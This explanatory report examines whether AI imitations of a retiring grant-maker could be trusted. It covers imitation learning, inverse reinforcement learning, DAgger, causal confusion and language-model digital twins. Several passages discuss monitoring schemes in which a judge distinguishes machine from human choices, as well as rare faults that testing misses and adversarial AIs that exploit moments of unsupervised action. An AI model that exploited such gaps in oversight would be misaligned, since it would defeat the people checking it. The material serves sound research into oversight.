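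Christiano then describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. He points out that by many natural measures, the best way for this robot to imitate the person is to fail every time.

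Each attempt can end in a fast success, a slow success or a collapse. The person's probabilities for these outcomes are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot succeeds slowly with probability s, its probabilities are 0, s and 1 − s. When each makes one attempt, their outcomes match only if both piles collapse, which has probability 0.05 × (1 − s). This probability is highest when the robot always fails (s = 0).

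KL divergence gives the same answer. The divergence of the robot from the person is a sum over the outcomes the robot might produce, where each term is the robot's probability of that outcome times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability to the person's. If the robot always fails, the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot succeeds slowly with any probability s above zero, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly and the sum therefore includes the term s × ln(s/0).

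| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person | KL divergence | How often the best judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The last column is for a judge who sees one attempt, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Nothing the robot can do is harder to detect than always failing. The robot in the middle row is equally hard to detect, but the robot that always does the job is the easiest.

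Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not help. The reversed divergence measures how badly the robot's probabilities predict the person's actions, as the penalty in behaviour cloning does. It is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot has no chance of the fast success that the person sometimes achieves.

The same thing could happen to Rosa's charity. Suppose she phones a clinic before making any large grant, and refuses the grant in the 5% of cases when nobody answers. Her copy can't make phone calls. It could make a sensible decision by checking the clinic's accounts instead, but Rosa has never done that. A copy trained to be as hard as possible to tell from her might therefore refuse every large grant.

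One could use a measure that treats a slow success as close to a fast one. This would work for blocks, where building the tower obviously matters more than how long it takes. It is much harder to say which of two long assessments is closer to the one Rosa would have written, and whoever designs the measure is again deciding what matters. Better training might also remove the problem if the robot only lacks practice, but not if its arm is too slow.

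Christiano concludes that a robot imitating its user isn't guaranteed to do only what the user would do, and that people shouldn't want this guarantee, since the robot's best option is something the person never does. An imperfect imitator's behaviour depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach. He thinks it's sensible to fall back on having the AI maximise something, such as a rater's score for its actions, but he also wanted to repair imitation, because maximising has its own dangers.

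### Changing how the person does the task

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes to fix this by having the person do the task in a way that the machine can copy. A judge sees attempts by both and guesses whose they are. The machine tries to look like the person. The person must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like the machine. In the block example, the person would soon learn to take ten seconds. The judge could then no longer tell them apart by speed but could still identify the robot if its stack collapsed, so the robot's best policy would be to stack the blocks slowly.

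Christiano likes this arrangement because the machine is rewarded only for fooling the judge, not for its effects on the world. The person makes all the decisions about how to do the task. Christiano expects this to make an engineered catastrophe much less likely. If the judge is intelligent enough to recognise a catastrophic action, it will also attribute that action to the machine, so the machine has a reason to avoid it and the operators can block it.

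The method can teach only what Christiano calls the intersection of the person's and the machine's abilities. If the person can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, the method can't teach the machine to move at all. More exactly, the method fails if the judge can divide all the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that the person can't learn any of and one that the machine can't learn any of. To get beyond the intersection, the person would need help from AI systems trained earlier, in repeated rounds, and Christiano was unsure how often this would work.

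The person also has to understand how the judge tells human from machine. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. The judge may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. A machine trained to satisfy that judge would keep trying to collect stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise score as well as the person. The person can fix this by ignoring the stars while the judge learns a new rule. In harder games the person and the machine might move in completely different ways, and the person might have to play through an AI-controlled character that accepts instructions such as "go to that point".

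To meet the copy halfway, Rosa would stop phoning clinics and learn to judge them from their accounts instead. The copy might then match her very well. But if she had used those calls to find out whether the nurses were afraid of their director, and cared about the answer, the copy would match a Rosa who had stopped asking. The method ensures that the task gets done, but it preserves her values only if she can still act on them in the new way of working. It also requires her to be available, and she is retiring.

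### Faults that tests rarely find

Suppose the trustees have a copy that Rosa's colleagues can't tell from her, but it has a serious fault that appears in one situation in a million. They give it 100,000 test applications chosen at random. The chance that a single test misses the fault is 0.999999, so the chance that they all miss it is 0.999999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the trustees would need about three million tests. If Rosa spent five minutes deciding each case for comparison, 100,000 cases would take her about four working years, and three million would take about 125.

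Even if the fault appeared, the testers might not notice it. If Rosa would change her mind on 5% of applications when she saw them again, a perfect copy would disagree with her about 5,000 times in 100,000 tests. With that many disagreements expected, one terrible decision by a faulty copy could easily be missed unless someone checked how bad each disagreement was. The average measures have the same weakness, since a complete reversal of Rosa's values in one situation in a million would lower the rate of agreement by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

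The calculation also assumes that the new job will involve the same mix of situations as the tests, which is unlikely when applicants are using AI to search for the copy's mistakes. The trustees would do better to search for mistakes themselves, using a distinguisher that chooses the cases. Christiano's scheme does something similar with systems already in use. Occasionally, at random or when an adversarial AI flags a possible mistake, the system pauses before acting and calls in a human overseer. The overseer decides what to do without seeing the machine's choice, and the judge then tries to tell the two decisions apart. This can catch a mistake before it does harm, if the adversarial AI is at least roughly as good at finding mistakes as the applicants are.

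### Testing an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that brain emulation has no standard evaluation criteria. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that test whether a model can predict a brain's future activity from its past activity and wiring. The report calls for broader tests, including tests of how a model behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled disturbances. Disturbances are useful because several models may fit the same recordings of an undisturbed brain but respond differently when an experimenter silences some neurons.

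Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests at several levels. Some would compare the network's activity with the original brain's, including how often neurons fire, how their firing is correlated and how they respond to stimuli. Others come from psychology. In one, the subject sees the name of a colour printed in a different colour and names the colour of the ink. In another, the subject says whether a letter matches the one shown a certain number of steps earlier. The battery would also cover personal memories and the person's field of work. The aim is to match the original, not to score highly, so if Rosa is dyslexic, her emulation should be too.

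They would also check the tests themselves. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability, like noise in the brain, affects how close the match must be. Rosa's scores vary from day to day, so her emulation's scores don't need to match hers more closely than hers match each other. An emulation has one advantage as a test subject, which is that engineers can run it again with shorter time steps or more precise numbers. If its scores change, they know the original settings were too crude.

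There is no agreed battery of tests, and Linssen and Koene do not know which tests are essential or what scores would be good enough. They call even a comprehensive battery a "necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity. The tests they describe in most detail measure abilities, and an emulation could match Rosa on all of those while caring about different things. They also expect that leaving the body would by itself change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals, so they suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such changes confuse the comparison. That makes sense for finding errors in the emulation, but the trustees would need to test it again later because they fear a change of goals.

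Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of criteria for success. For an "individual brain emulation", the emulation's activity must be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. This is a fairly weak requirement, since an emulation could be more like Rosa than like anyone else alive and still be much more ruthless than she is. A later criterion is that the emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job. At the limit, it would pass a *personalised Turing test*, in which people who know the original can't tell whether the original or the emulation is answering them. They consider such social criteria poorly understood and hard to turn into practical tests, so they concentrate on the earlier ones.

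The personalised test uses knowledge that a standard battery lacks. Rosa's former deputy might notice at once that the copy was too polite about a surgeon Rosa couldn't stand. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that it might work to ask about a childhood memory that is missing from someone's diary. A language model trained on the diary would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Rosa's sister could spot an invented memory if she had been there at the time. But nobody has seen Rosa handle a budget a thousand times larger than her old one, so her friends could only guess what she would do with it.

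## Why copying behaviour can fail in new situations

Instead of asking Rosa's friends, the trustees might use the past decisions in her files to infer what she values, and then have an AI pursue it. This is hard because very different values can lead to the same decisions. Alternatively, they could train a model to decide as she did without working out what she was trying to achieve, but the model's small errors can add up.

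### Three Rosas who make the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, from the person's behaviour. A reward function would help a copy of that person in a new job. For example, "save as many lives as the money allows" is much shorter than a record of ten years of decisions, and it still makes sense when the budget grows.

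Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer can learn about a person's reward function from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They generously assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

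Suppose Rosa values saving lives and is good at choosing projects that save them. Her behaviour is π = p(R), where R is her reward function and p is the planner that turns it into behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This pair describes a Rosa who wants children to die of malaria but always does what best prevents it. Another planner ignores the reward function and produces π whatever it receives. It describes a Rosa who funds malaria trials by reflex and may value nothing at all.

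| Rosa | Reward function | How she chooses | What an AI pursuing her reward would do with the new budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | R | Serves R well | Save lives |
| Reversed | −R | Does the opposite of what −R recommends | Cost lives |
| Indifferent | 0 | Ignores the reward | Anything |

All three fit every decision Rosa has made or ever would make. In fact, Armstrong and Mindermann show that every possible reward function fits her policy if it is paired with the right planner. They also apply an earlier theorem about *regret*, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best achievable. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible, and we cannot rule that function out from Rosa's behaviour alone.

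The usual advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it's about as simple as the sensible one. The indifferent pair can be built from the simplest pair that fits Rosa. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns that pair's program into a program for π, and adding another, "output this whatever the reward", turns that into the indifferent planner. The indifferent pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits her.

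The sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to contain both Rosa's policy and a division of it into values and mistakes. Her extra grants to her old university might express a loyalty she stands by or a bias she regrets, and the policy is the same either way. People's judgements about which it is vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex but do not prove it. Their proofs about the other pairs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program.

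### Assumptions and experiments that help

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. Engineers could build in some of these *normative assumptions*. A common one is that people choose sensibly but with some randomness, so that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. This rules out the reversed Rosa, who reliably chooses what she values least.

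Some ambiguity remains even then. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists deal with it. Suppose Rosa sees 1,000 kinds of application and can fund each one, refuse it or ask for more data. There are 3,000 rewards to find, but her three probabilities for each kind must add up to one, so her policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. The other 1,000 must come from an assumption, such as a known value for every refusal. Researchers often also assume that they know how much the person discounts the future and that the person correctly predicts the results of each action.

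Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their broader analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model of that link before the inference fails.

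An AI might do better by learning the person's biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), researchers simulated people with five kinds of bias. Algorithms that learned the bias generally earned more of the available reward than algorithms that assumed a fixed model, although assuming perfect rationality worked better for some simulated people whose choices contained no noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that biases can be informative if the AI models them correctly. For example, if Rosa is known to overrate whatever she read about last, and she turns down a project just after reading a glowing report on it, she must think very little of it. According to the same paper, wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than learning nothing from the behaviour.

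Another remedy is to watch the person in more varied conditions. If every clinic Rosa funded had both cheap vaccines and good roads, her files can't show which she cared about, but her decision about a clinic with only one of them might. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proved that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead to results can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover it up to a constant. Both results assume a particular link between reward and choice. Without such an assumption, more environments would not expose the reversed Rosa, because she behaves like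 the sensible one in all of them.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a different reason for optimism. People value many things as means to other things, so an AI that knows some of Rosa's values can infer more. For example, it could infer that people would want to avoid a new kind of catastrophe without having seen them respond to one. This would help a great deal with a thousandfold budget, where people would pursue the same ends through mostly new options. This inference assumes that people are reasonably good at choosing means to their ends, which is another normative assumption, though almost everyone accepts it.

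None of this would matter for a copy that matched Rosa in every possible situation. Like Block's table, it would contain her policy. The three Rosas have the same policy, so the copy would make the same grants as the real Rosa, whichever of the three she was. It would meet the same-choice standard without anyone inferring her values.

To meet the endorsement standard, however, the copy must refuse the useless clinic with the moving letter, even though Rosa would have funded it. Someone therefore has to decide that her weakness for such letters is part of her planner, not her reward function. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* describes the same difficulty for an AI meant to outperform experts. Such an AI needs a model of the experts' mistakes, and predictive accuracy can't show whether that model is right.

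### How small errors add up

A real copy won't match Rosa in every situation. Suppose it makes 100 decisions in a row, each adding to the collection of projects left by the earlier ones. Whenever the collection looks like one that Rosa managed, the copy has a 1% chance of deciding wrongly. Each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1.

If someone corrects every mistake before the next decision, the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 0.01 = 1. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the charity with a collection unlike any of Rosa's, and the copy gets every later decision wrong too. The chance that the copy has made a mistake by decision t is 1 − 0.99<sup>t</sup>. Adding this up for all 100 decisions gives the expected number of mistakes, 100 − (0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.99<sup>100</sup>), which is about 37. The copy is equally accurate on Rosa's old files in both cases.

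Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on such losses. Suppose the copy makes T decisions and disagrees with the person at an average rate of ε in the situations the person visits. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε, the sum of the chances for each decision. One disagreement can spoil at most T decisions, with a loss of up to 1 on each. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T<sup>2</sup>ε.

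The cost also can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T<sup>2</sup>ε. In the example both are 100, so the limit adds no information. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10, and the cost when no mistake can be undone is about 4.9. If the copy makes 200 decisions instead of 100, the limit rises to 40 and the cost nearly quadruples, to about 19.

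How bad this gets depends on whether the person could recover from the copy's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total harm if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the copy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, then over T steps it does at most uTε more harm than the expert would. A one-year pilot grant to the wrong clinic has a small u, because Rosa would not renew it. A hospital in the wrong town has a large u, and the new budget will pay for more hospitals.

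### Asking the person what to do next

The uTε limit requires a low error rate in the situations the copy itself gets into, and Rosa's files don't cover those. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The builders train a first copy on the expert's recorded decisions and let it act. They note the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the data and train a new copy on everything. They repeat this many times and keep the copy that does best in testing. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor copy doesn't waste time in situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, *Super Mario Bros.* and handwriting recognition.

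The charity could let the copy run a pretend fund for a year. If it ended up with far too many diagnostic devices, the trustees would show Rosa that collection and ask what she would do next. Her answer would give the next copy an example of how to recover. But the builders have to give the pretend fund the new budget and the AI-written applications, or the exercise will only cover the mistakes the copy makes in the old job. Gao and colleagues also point out that the guarantee assumes the learner can achieve a low error in the situations it visits, and that it doesn't promise good performance from limited data.

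The method is also awkward for the experts who correct the robot. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that when control keeps switching between the robot and an expert, the robot can oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe state and hands control back afterwards. More recent systems use force feedback and let the expert nudge the robot while it moves, but the expert then has to adapt to the robot. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* proposes making the robot's policy adapt to the expert instead. DAgger has also been applied to language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes this approach, in which a teacher supplies the right action in the states the student reaches.

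### Newer theory about compounding errors

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning from recordings can do much better than previously thought. For over a decade, the standard view was that its errors grow with the square of the number of decisions, and that asking the expert avoids this. The paper studied the penalty that behaviour cloning normally uses, −ln π(a | s, θ). Summed over a whole run of decisions, this penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the run, so training fits whole runs as well as single decisions. If the copy's runs have nearly the same probabilities as the person's, there is no further compounding, because the runs already include the consequences of every mistake.

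For a consistent expert who follows the same rule at every step, the older analysis gave an expected loss proportional to H<sup>2</sup>/n, where H is the number of decisions in a run and n is the number of recorded runs. Foster and colleagues reduced this to H/n, and the dependence on H disappears if the total possible loss in a run has a fixed limit. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy, consulting the expert can't improve on cloning.

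The arithmetic behind the 37 is still right because it starts from a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues show how good a copy the recordings can produce. Rosa's case does not fit the conditions of their result very well. She has had one career, so n is 1. The builders could count each year as a separate run, but then the result would cover only one-year runs. The result also assumes that the copy will work in the same environment as the expert, so it covers the shift that the copy causes but not the new budget. Finally, it requires one of the models under consideration to match the expert exactly.

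*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no available model matches the person. This is the normal case for Rosa, who used to notice things in meetings that never reached the files. Suppose the best available model is at a squared distance of 0.001 from her, measured by comparing the probabilities of whole histories. Ordinary training can then return a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to the number of decisions, reaching about 0.1 over a hundred decisions. The paper finds that this growth is avoidable in principle, but gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general.

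Mistakes in the recordings are another problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that is meant to match an expert at their best, but is shown an expert who slips with a fixed probability at each step. Suppose Rosa is too tired to judge properly in 10% of her decisions. The chance that she makes 100 decisions without a slip is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000, so almost no recording of that length is free of mistakes. They proved that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows exactly how the expert slips. If the learner can instead ask the same error-prone expert about the situations it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, a method of this kind clearly beat cloning when the expert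 was noisy, and did about as well when the expert wasn't.

The worst results concern actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a robot's arm. A copy can be exactly right most of the time when choosing between "fund" and "refuse", but its choice of angle is nearly always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10% a step is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances would die away if the robot did nothing.

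The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose corrections suit that world. The recordings are not enough to determine which world the learner is in. If the learner copies corrections meant for the other world, it makes its own errors worse. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would be a bad imitation. If disturbances do not die away by themselves, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of the expert can avoid this problem in general.

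Robot builders had already found partial remedies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why they work. With *action chunking*, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions before it looks again. In a stable system, this gives its errors time to fade before it can react badly to them. If the system is less stable, the builders can add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data includes small deviations and the expert's recoveries from them. On a simulated running robot, adding noise worked as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

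The trustees could borrow the idea in Rosa's last year by adding a few randomly chosen projects to her collection and recording what she did about them. She would have to answer far fewer hypothetical questions than under DAgger. However, the recordings would only show her recovering from situations close to her usual ones, and having a thousand times the budget isn't close. It is also unclear how much of the theory for continuous actions applies to grants. Sums of money vary continuously, but nobody has shown that a charity amplifies small errors as some physical systems do.

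### Learning the wrong reasons

A model can predict a person's decisions well by relying on something that had no influence on them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well, because the driver usually keeps braking after the light comes on. On the road it fails, because the light never comes on until the model brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians, and drives well.

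The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also report results from a realistic driving simulation by Wang and colleagues. One model was given the car's recent positions, and an otherwise identical model was not. The model with the history was better at predicting driving it had not trained on, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better. But it drove only about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision figures varied a lot.

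De Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the screen of several Atari games, as a small number in the corner, and made a similar change to two simulated control tasks. Models that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In *Pong*, the model with the extra number predicted the expert's actions better but played worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating the previous action as a widespread form of this fault.

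Something similar could easily happen with Rosa's files. Suppose that once she had privately decided to fund a clinic, her deputy booked a site visit and entered the date in the file before she formally approved the grant. A model could reach 98% agreement by approving every application with a visit booked, even though the visits resulted from her decisions. In the new job, the deputy books a visit only after the copy shows some interest, and the copy shows none until a visit is booked, so good clinics get nothing. Or an applicant's AI discovers the pattern and books the visits itself. Rosa's habit of renewing most grants could also cause a copycat error. A copy might learn to fund whatever it funded last year, and keep paying a clinic after its director had begun stealing the drugs.

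Testing on old files cannot catch this, because the misleading clue is just as reliable there. Removing the visit dates would make the copy look worse and work better, but someone would have to know that they were the problem. Researchers have tried several ways of finding out:

- de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, and then looked for the subset that held up when the model acted or when they asked the expert about cases where the subsets disagreed. On the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger. On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't help, but letting the model play and checking its score did.
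- *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and fail when someone moves the bowl. Putting the bowl somewhere else during training would break the link.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, and trains the model to attend to the same things. If Rosa never glanced at the visit date, her eye movements would be a useful clue.

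### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The basic version of DAgger asks the expert about every situation the copy reaches, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Ideally, the copy would ask only when it might otherwise do something the expert wouldn't. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that does this and proves that it works even if the world never resets after a mistake.

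The imitator starts with a large set of possible models of the person and gives each a weight. After each of the person's decisions, the imitator raises the weight of the models that predicted it well. It then uses only the models whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those with higher weights. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to decide.

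Suppose two serious models of Rosa remain. When an ordinary clinic asks for money, one model gives a probability of 0.7 that she funds it, 0.2 that she asks for more data and 0.1 that she refuses. The other gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest values for each action are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the imitator acts alone 80% of the time. Then a government asks for a billion pounds. One model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The lowest values now add up to 0.15, so the imitator asks Rosa 85% of the time. It funds the project without asking her only 5% of the time, because one model gives funding a probability of only 0.05.

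The main guarantee is that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it's also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This holds as long as the true model of the person stays among those the imitator still considers seriously. The probability of that is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, the probability is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks the person less and less often, though it may never stop completely.

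One experiment tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request from a client. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The proven limits are much weaker than this performance. Making α ten times smaller for more safety raises the limit on questions a thousandfold. If a disaster becomes ten billion times less likely when Rosa acts, the imitator's guarantee against it may improve only tenfold or less.

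Rosa's case also fits the guarantee's assumptions poorly. The starting set must include the true model of her, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, but an applicant's AI that could tell when the copy was deciding alone would save its worst applications for those moments. The guarantee covers only what Rosa would have made unlikely, so it doesn't protect against a letter that would have fooled her too. The imitator would also ask for her help most often at the start of the new job, which is when she retires.

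In later work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues use the same cautious imitator as the trusted policy that an AI must not stray from. An ordinary imitator gives some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, and a reward-seeking system can exploit them. They summarise the ordinary imitator's rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and the cautious one's as "Don't do anything I might never do". They also call the cautious imitator intractable, meaning nobody could run it in practice.

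Robots already use rougher versions. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which trains several copies of a policy and asks for help when they disagree or when it estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task. This saves the expert's time and catches many unfamiliar situations. But a handful of trained networks isn't guaranteed to include the true model. If every copy of Rosa has learned to look for a site visit, they will all approve the same bad clinic and none will ask her.

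## What language models that imitate particular people show

Rosa's trustees may not need to build an imitator from scratch. A large language model has already learned a great deal about people from text, so the trustees could give it her files and ask it to answer as she would. Researchers have made such copies, often called digital twins, of several thousand real people and compared the copies' answers with the people's own. Nearly all of these tests use surveys and psychological experiments, which are much easier than Rosa's new job, so a copy that does badly on them is unlikely to be ready for that job.

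### Scoring a copy against the person's own consistency

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. They then gave a language model each person's whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and beliefs. The model's answers matched the person's own 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

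But two weeks later, the participants themselves repeated only 81% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided each copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the score is 68/80, or 0.85. The average score in the study was also 0.85, compared with 0.71 for copies that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

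The score doesn't correct for answers that are easy to guess. Suppose 70% of people support a policy, and people repeat their answers about it 80% of the time. A model that always answers "support" scores 70/80, or 0.875, with no information about anyone. It is wrong about everyone who opposes the policy.

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Copies given only demographic facts matched 60.4% of the survey answers. The interview raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

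They also ran the model with no information about anyone, to check whether the copies were just giving generic answers. The demographic copies matched this generic model's answers 75% of the time, but matched those of the people they were imitating only 61% of the time. The copies with both the interview and the survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time. This is good evidence that a language model can pick up something individual about a person.

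Longer interviews improved accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the other half or so, the model had to rely on what it had learned about people in general.

### New questions for the same people

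*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building such copies. 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, including questions from well-known psychology experiments. The researchers held back 88 questions for testing and asked them twice. The copies scored 71.7% on these and the participants' repeated answers scored 81.7%, a ratio of 0.88.

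This measure gives partial credit for close answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random answers therefore score 59.2%. The twins covered (71.7 − 59.2)/(81.7 − 59.2), or about 56%, of the distance between random answers and the participants' own consistency.

The model might also have read about some of the experiments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the same people to 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part.

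| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The question only | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the model only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than it was with no information about the person. Their advantage over 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. The correlation was still weak, at 0.20 where 1 would be perfect.

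Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but the second pair is in the right order. The right order isn't enough for the trustees, because a copy of Rosa could favour rural clinics more than copies of other grant-makers do and still give them far less than she would.

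The twins also went wrong in five systematic ways. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's answers than to the participants'. Where they departed from the generic model, they relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, and more acceptance of technologies such as hiring algorithms, than the participants' did. Their answers were also more rational and better informed than the participants'.

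There was an exception to this last fault. People tend to stay with whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this habit strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues had designed. Presumably the model had learned about the classic experiment from its training text. So a copy may reproduce a human weakness where textbooks describe it but not in situations they don't cover, such as Rosa deciding what to do with a billion pounds.

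### How much of the individual the copies capture

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language-model copies of people with a simple baseline that uses no information about the person. For each question, the baseline predicts that the person will give the average of everyone else's answers. It was more accurate than the copies in all four public datasets examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

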